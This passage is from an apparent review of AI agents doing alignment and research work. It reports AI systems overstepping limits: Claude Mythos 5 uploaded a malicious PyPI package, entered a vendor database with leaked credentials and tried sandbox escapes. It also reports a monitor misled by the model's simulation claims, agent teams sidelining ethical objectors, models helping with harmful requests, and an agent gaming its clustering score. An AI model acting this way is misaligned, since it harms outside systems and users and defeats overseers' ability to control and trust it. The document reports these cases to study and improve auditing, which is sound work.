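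Here "team" and "newer model" are each 1 or 0, so β₁ is the team's advantage with the older model and β₁ + β₃ is its advantage with the newer one. On the ten consulting tasks, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business goals, on a 0-to-1 scale. With Opus 4.5, the advantage was 0.550 − 0.488, or about 0.06.

The team's lead shrank because its business score fell with the newer model, while the single agent's score fell only slightly. Single Opus 4.1 agents often refused to write a harmful proposal, but in teams, the other agents left objectors out of later emails and finished the work. Opus 4.1 teams scored 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents, and this gap shrank to 0.05 with Opus 4.5. Much of the apparent benefit of adding agents therefore probably came from ignoring ethical limits. An alignment team that has to improve one behavior without damaging others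 could produce a similarly misleading gain by ignoring the damage.

The upgrade didn't have this effect everywhere. On a task of recommending news articles, the team's business advantage was about 0.1 with both models. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents and found that the results didn't depend strongly on team structure. With the weaker GPT-5 mini, teams did worse than single agents because members often failed to send properly formatted emails.

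Larger teams of agents are harder to coordinate, and better models reduce some of the difficulty. Anthropic tested five Claude models by having teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. As teams grew, the share of proposed code changes that reached the finished program fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Newer models got most of their changes into the program, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Even so, every team's game was bad, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste.

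Groups of agents also struggle to combine evidence, as the outer agent did when it pooled investigations in the auditing game. In a further test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports the related finding that teams that outperform a single agent at answering a question once often do worse than a single agent on tasks that take many steps of interaction.

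### Changing the model in interpretability work

Few alignment studies vary only the agent's model. Khan and colleagues did this for circuits, where the choice of model mattered more than an added round of testing. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on finding SAE features. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, an agent had to pick the feature that best matched it from 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B. The agent could test any number of passages to see which features they activated before submitting its choice.

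The score averages three measures. The first compares how prominently the feature activates with how prominently an expert's chosen feature does. The second tests whether the feature separates the concept from similar text. The third, steering, tests whether artificially increasing the feature makes the model write about the concept. Scores ranged from 50.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 65.8 for Kimi K3, compared with 85.6 for the experts' choices. The models' ranking largely matched their ranking on a general capability index, with a correlation of 0.80.

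More capable models tend to be better at this work, but the top five were within 3.3 points of each other. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across its three runs. Among the best models, rerunning an agent and keeping its best answer might help as much as switching models, if someone could tell which answer was best.

The agents were furthest behind on steering, where the best model scored 31.5 and the experts' features scored 57.8. The agents could only measure activations, so they couldn't try steering before submitting an answer, whereas some of the expert features came from a public collection of features already used for steering. The gap is therefore not good evidence of a limit on the agents' ability, and a steering tool might close more of it than extra agents or a better model would. The comparison between models is also flawed, because two of OpenAI's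 models ran in different software from the rest. Each agent also decided how long to work, so some of the better scores may reflect more labor.

### A grid for weak-to-strong supervision

None of these studies varies the number of agents, the model and the compute separately on an alignment problem. Weak-to-strong supervision would be a good agenda for such an experiment, because it already has a score and agents need compute to train models. A reasonable grid would be:

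| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Agents per team | 2, 6 or 18 |
| Model running the agents | An older and a newer model from one developer |
| GPU budget for the whole team | 200 or 800 GPU-hours |
| Repeats | 5 teams for each combination |

This gives 60 teams. Running each for 48 hours would take 24,960 agent-hours and cost roughly $550,000 at the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid for agents and compute. The GPU budget has to be set per team, because a per-agent budget would give a team of 18 nine times the compute of a team of two. Every agent should also receive a random direction from the same long list, because larger teams could lose their advantage if all their agents started with the same idea.

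The agents could optimize their methods on chat and math. Each team would then name one method, and researchers would score it once, using a larger teacher and student, on tasks the agents had never seen. This held-out score should determine the result.

Five repeats are needed because single runs vary too much to trust. If teams of the same kind differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 in the share of the gap they recover, comparing all 20 teams of 18 agents with all 20 teams of two would give a standard error of about 0.03. The comparison could then detect a rise from 0.50 to 0.60, an elasticity of only 0.08.

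The most useful comparison would be between 18 agents running the older model and two running the newer one, with the same GPU budget. If the older model's score levels off between 6 and 18 agents while two agents running the newer model do clearly better, extra labor is a poor substitute for capability on this problem. But if larger teams improve only with 800 GPU-hours, the smaller budget was limiting them, and testing only at that budget would have made extra agents look useless.

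Auditing agents would allow a much cheaper pilot. Researchers could repeat Sheshadri and colleagues' chat-only audits using two stronger agents, which would take 1,792 more runs and little GPU time. They could then compare how many faults each agent finds in 1, 4 and 16 attempts. They should plant new faults first, because descriptions of the published ones may be in newer models' training data.

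## Reports from laboratories and case studies

AI companies now use agents in their own audits and research, and some have published accounts of the results. These accounts rarely compare the work with what fewer agents or different instructions would have achieved, so they can't be used to estimate a labor elasticity. They can still establish that something happened, since a single transcript of a model helping to plan an attack shows that the model sometimes does this, however the auditors found it. But nobody knows how many failures the auditors overlooked unless later events expose some of them, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

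### What agents found in real audits

Anthropic reports on its auditing agent in every system card, the document it publishes with a new model. It introduced the agent in the Claude 4 card. In the same card, it first reported that its models occasionally alerted outsiders to apparent wrongdoing in test scenarios and that very long conversations could drift into intense gratitude and spiritual language.

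In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Their agent used 250 seed prompts to hold thousands of simulated conversations, most of them 32 turns long and some 80. The researchers then read Claude's summaries and reviewed transcripts themselves.

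GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web, usually without needing an elaborate pretext. Every model sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional, typically after pushing back for the first few turns. A short test could easily miss that change, so cheap agent labor was useful here. All of OpenAI's models also showed the whistleblowing that Anthropic had seen in its own models.

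Most of these failures were of known kinds, in models that Anthropic had not tested before. Bowman and colleagues call their seed prompts "fairly arbitrary" and say the absolute scores mean little, although clear differences between models are informative. The agent could also push a model toward a failure. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought. The agent added a list of press contacts to the files the model could see, and the model then emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues valued the exchange partly because no single team can think of every useful test.

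### The incidents that audits did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

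The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's live database. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

Pre-release auditing had found no sign of misalignment this severe, though earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behavior. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had searched for user credentials by reading the memory of running programs or using similar low-level access. But Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

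It has since added three scenarios to its standard audits. One reproduces the impossible cybersecurity exercise, and another gives the model a coding task that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The third imitates part of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The table shows how often three models misbehaved.

| Scenario | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
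|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to escape the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a scenario produces the problem 82% of the time, two runs have a 97% chance of revealing it. Even if a scenario written before the incidents had produced it only 5% of the time, 60 runs would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Anthropic could easily have done that many, so the audits mainly lacked the right test, and more conversations based on the old scenarios would probably not have helped much.

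The missing idea was to combine an impossible task with a confusing mixture of real and simulated evidence. This was a fairly modest step, because Anthropic already had a few training environments with deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The idea is more like the short suggestions that helped agents in earlier experiments than a new theory of alignment.

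The 82% also calls for caution because the auditing agent tries to provoke bad behavior, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. Whenever a model did severe harm in the new exercise, it had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

### Transcripts nobody had read closely

Labor was arguably scarce too. The incidents happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly ran before releasing models, so transcripts of the behavior already existed. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed it because the agents doing the search overlooked a set of evaluations with internet access.

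Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 770 years to read the 9.2 million at ten minutes each. Agents made the search possible, but by then people already knew what to look for.

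Closer reading might not have helped if the reviewer could be misled by the model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it classified the actions as allowed based on the model's references to a simulation. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Running more copies of the monitor on the original transcript would mostly have repeated the mistake.

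Evaluation also failed during the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with some of the environments that reward accepting failure and another without them. The difference on its alignment tests was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers this a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with lower scores better, a version trained with more alignment environments averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Here the developers already had a useful idea but lacked a test good enough to show its value.

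Company accounts can also change during an investigation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. METR is now investigating independently.

### How much labor has moved to agents

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. OpenAI says it now has an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

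If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of human work, the agents would have raised total labor to 4.1 times the human labor alone. That would increase useful output by about a third if the labor elasticity were 0.2, and roughly triple it if the elasticity were 0.8. We can't determine from the number of workdays which elasticity is closer to the truth.

OpenAI also reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those exclusions could make agents look better than they are if agents struggle most with work that is hard to judge, which includes much alignment research.

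Agents produced more text in every phase of research between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of that text. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The amount of text doesn't measure the importance of human ideas very well, because a good research direction may take only a sentence to write.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic based the figure on internal records such as Slack messages, and said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

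Neither company gives a separate figure for alignment research. The closest is Anthropic's estimate that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. The share of safety compute that went to AI-driven work was therefore about twice the share for research compute overall. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic considers these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. But safety is broader than alignment, and one week may not be typical.

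Anthropic and OpenAI each measured their own research, and they mostly measured inputs. Claude could lead twice as much of Anthropic's research without the company's audits catching any more faults. OpenAI has some evidence closer to useful output. Its researchers now ask other teams for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding sessions to troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but its compute grew substantially at the same time, so agents may not be the only cause.

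Checking also takes more work now. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see roughly 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

### Two research projects with good engineering and weak judgment

The two papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write, and that the original authors rejected, show in more detail what happens when nobody supplies a score. One addressed a question from the UK AI Security Institute about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle.

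The original authors said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, so the agents' starting ideas were not obviously bad. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas too soon, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one after five hours.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in some fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The stricter reviewer may have had good judgment, but because both papers were poor, a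 reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators, and nine of eleven wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, which produced a few minor findings that interested the original authors. For example, training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

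### Twelve weeks of automated research in production

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer project at Amazon, in which agents ran more than 220 experiments on two systems for recommending books. The project was not alignment research, but it is a useful case of how agents behave over weeks of expensive work.

In the first system, the score was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six recommendations. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four engineer-weeks of work by hand. One agent rewriting the training code raised this to 4.17%, and a second agent that repaired the code before each run helped bring it to 5.48%. When progress stalled, a third agent, which gave advice only at such times, wrote that the problem lay in how the system represented its input data and suggested describing each book by what customers bought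 with it. Three experiments later, the score had risen to 5.98%, the largest gain Chandran and colleagues trace to a single directive. The score later peaked at 6.90%, with an average of 6.18% across 11 test dates.

An agent can therefore sometimes suggest a change of direction that another agent has missed. But the advising agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the research agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gain may have come partly from using a stronger model. Nobody ran the same project without the advice, and Chandran and colleagues acknowledge that running more experiments could by itself explain some of the improvement.

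People redirected the second system, which grouped similar books together. The agent alone raised the system's main score from 0.348 to 0.691. The researchers later decided to use only the books' content, and the score fell to 0.633, partly because they had also added a constraint on genre. They then added data on customer behavior, which led to the best score, 0.735. The agent's own search produced the largest gain, while human direction helped it past a plateau but also led it into one poor approach.

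The agent repeated some mistakes, testing 100 passes through the training data at least six times even though its instructions said this didn't work. It also found it could raise the score by splitting books into groups too small to be useful, and people had to add a constraint to stop it. All these scores are offline proxies, and Chandran and colleagues had not yet shown that the changes helped customers. A method that looked good in small weak-to-strong experiments had already failed to give a measurable gain in production.

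One of the most useful ideas in the project had nothing to do with the assigned score. During an unrelated experiment on the first system, the agent noticed that about 83% of the books in the catalog had no representation because they had no purchase data. It designed a way to represent them from their text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, but the agent's instructions happened to include statistics that revealed the gap. Chandran and colleagues think that without those statistics, the agent would have kept optimizing the other 17% indefinitely.
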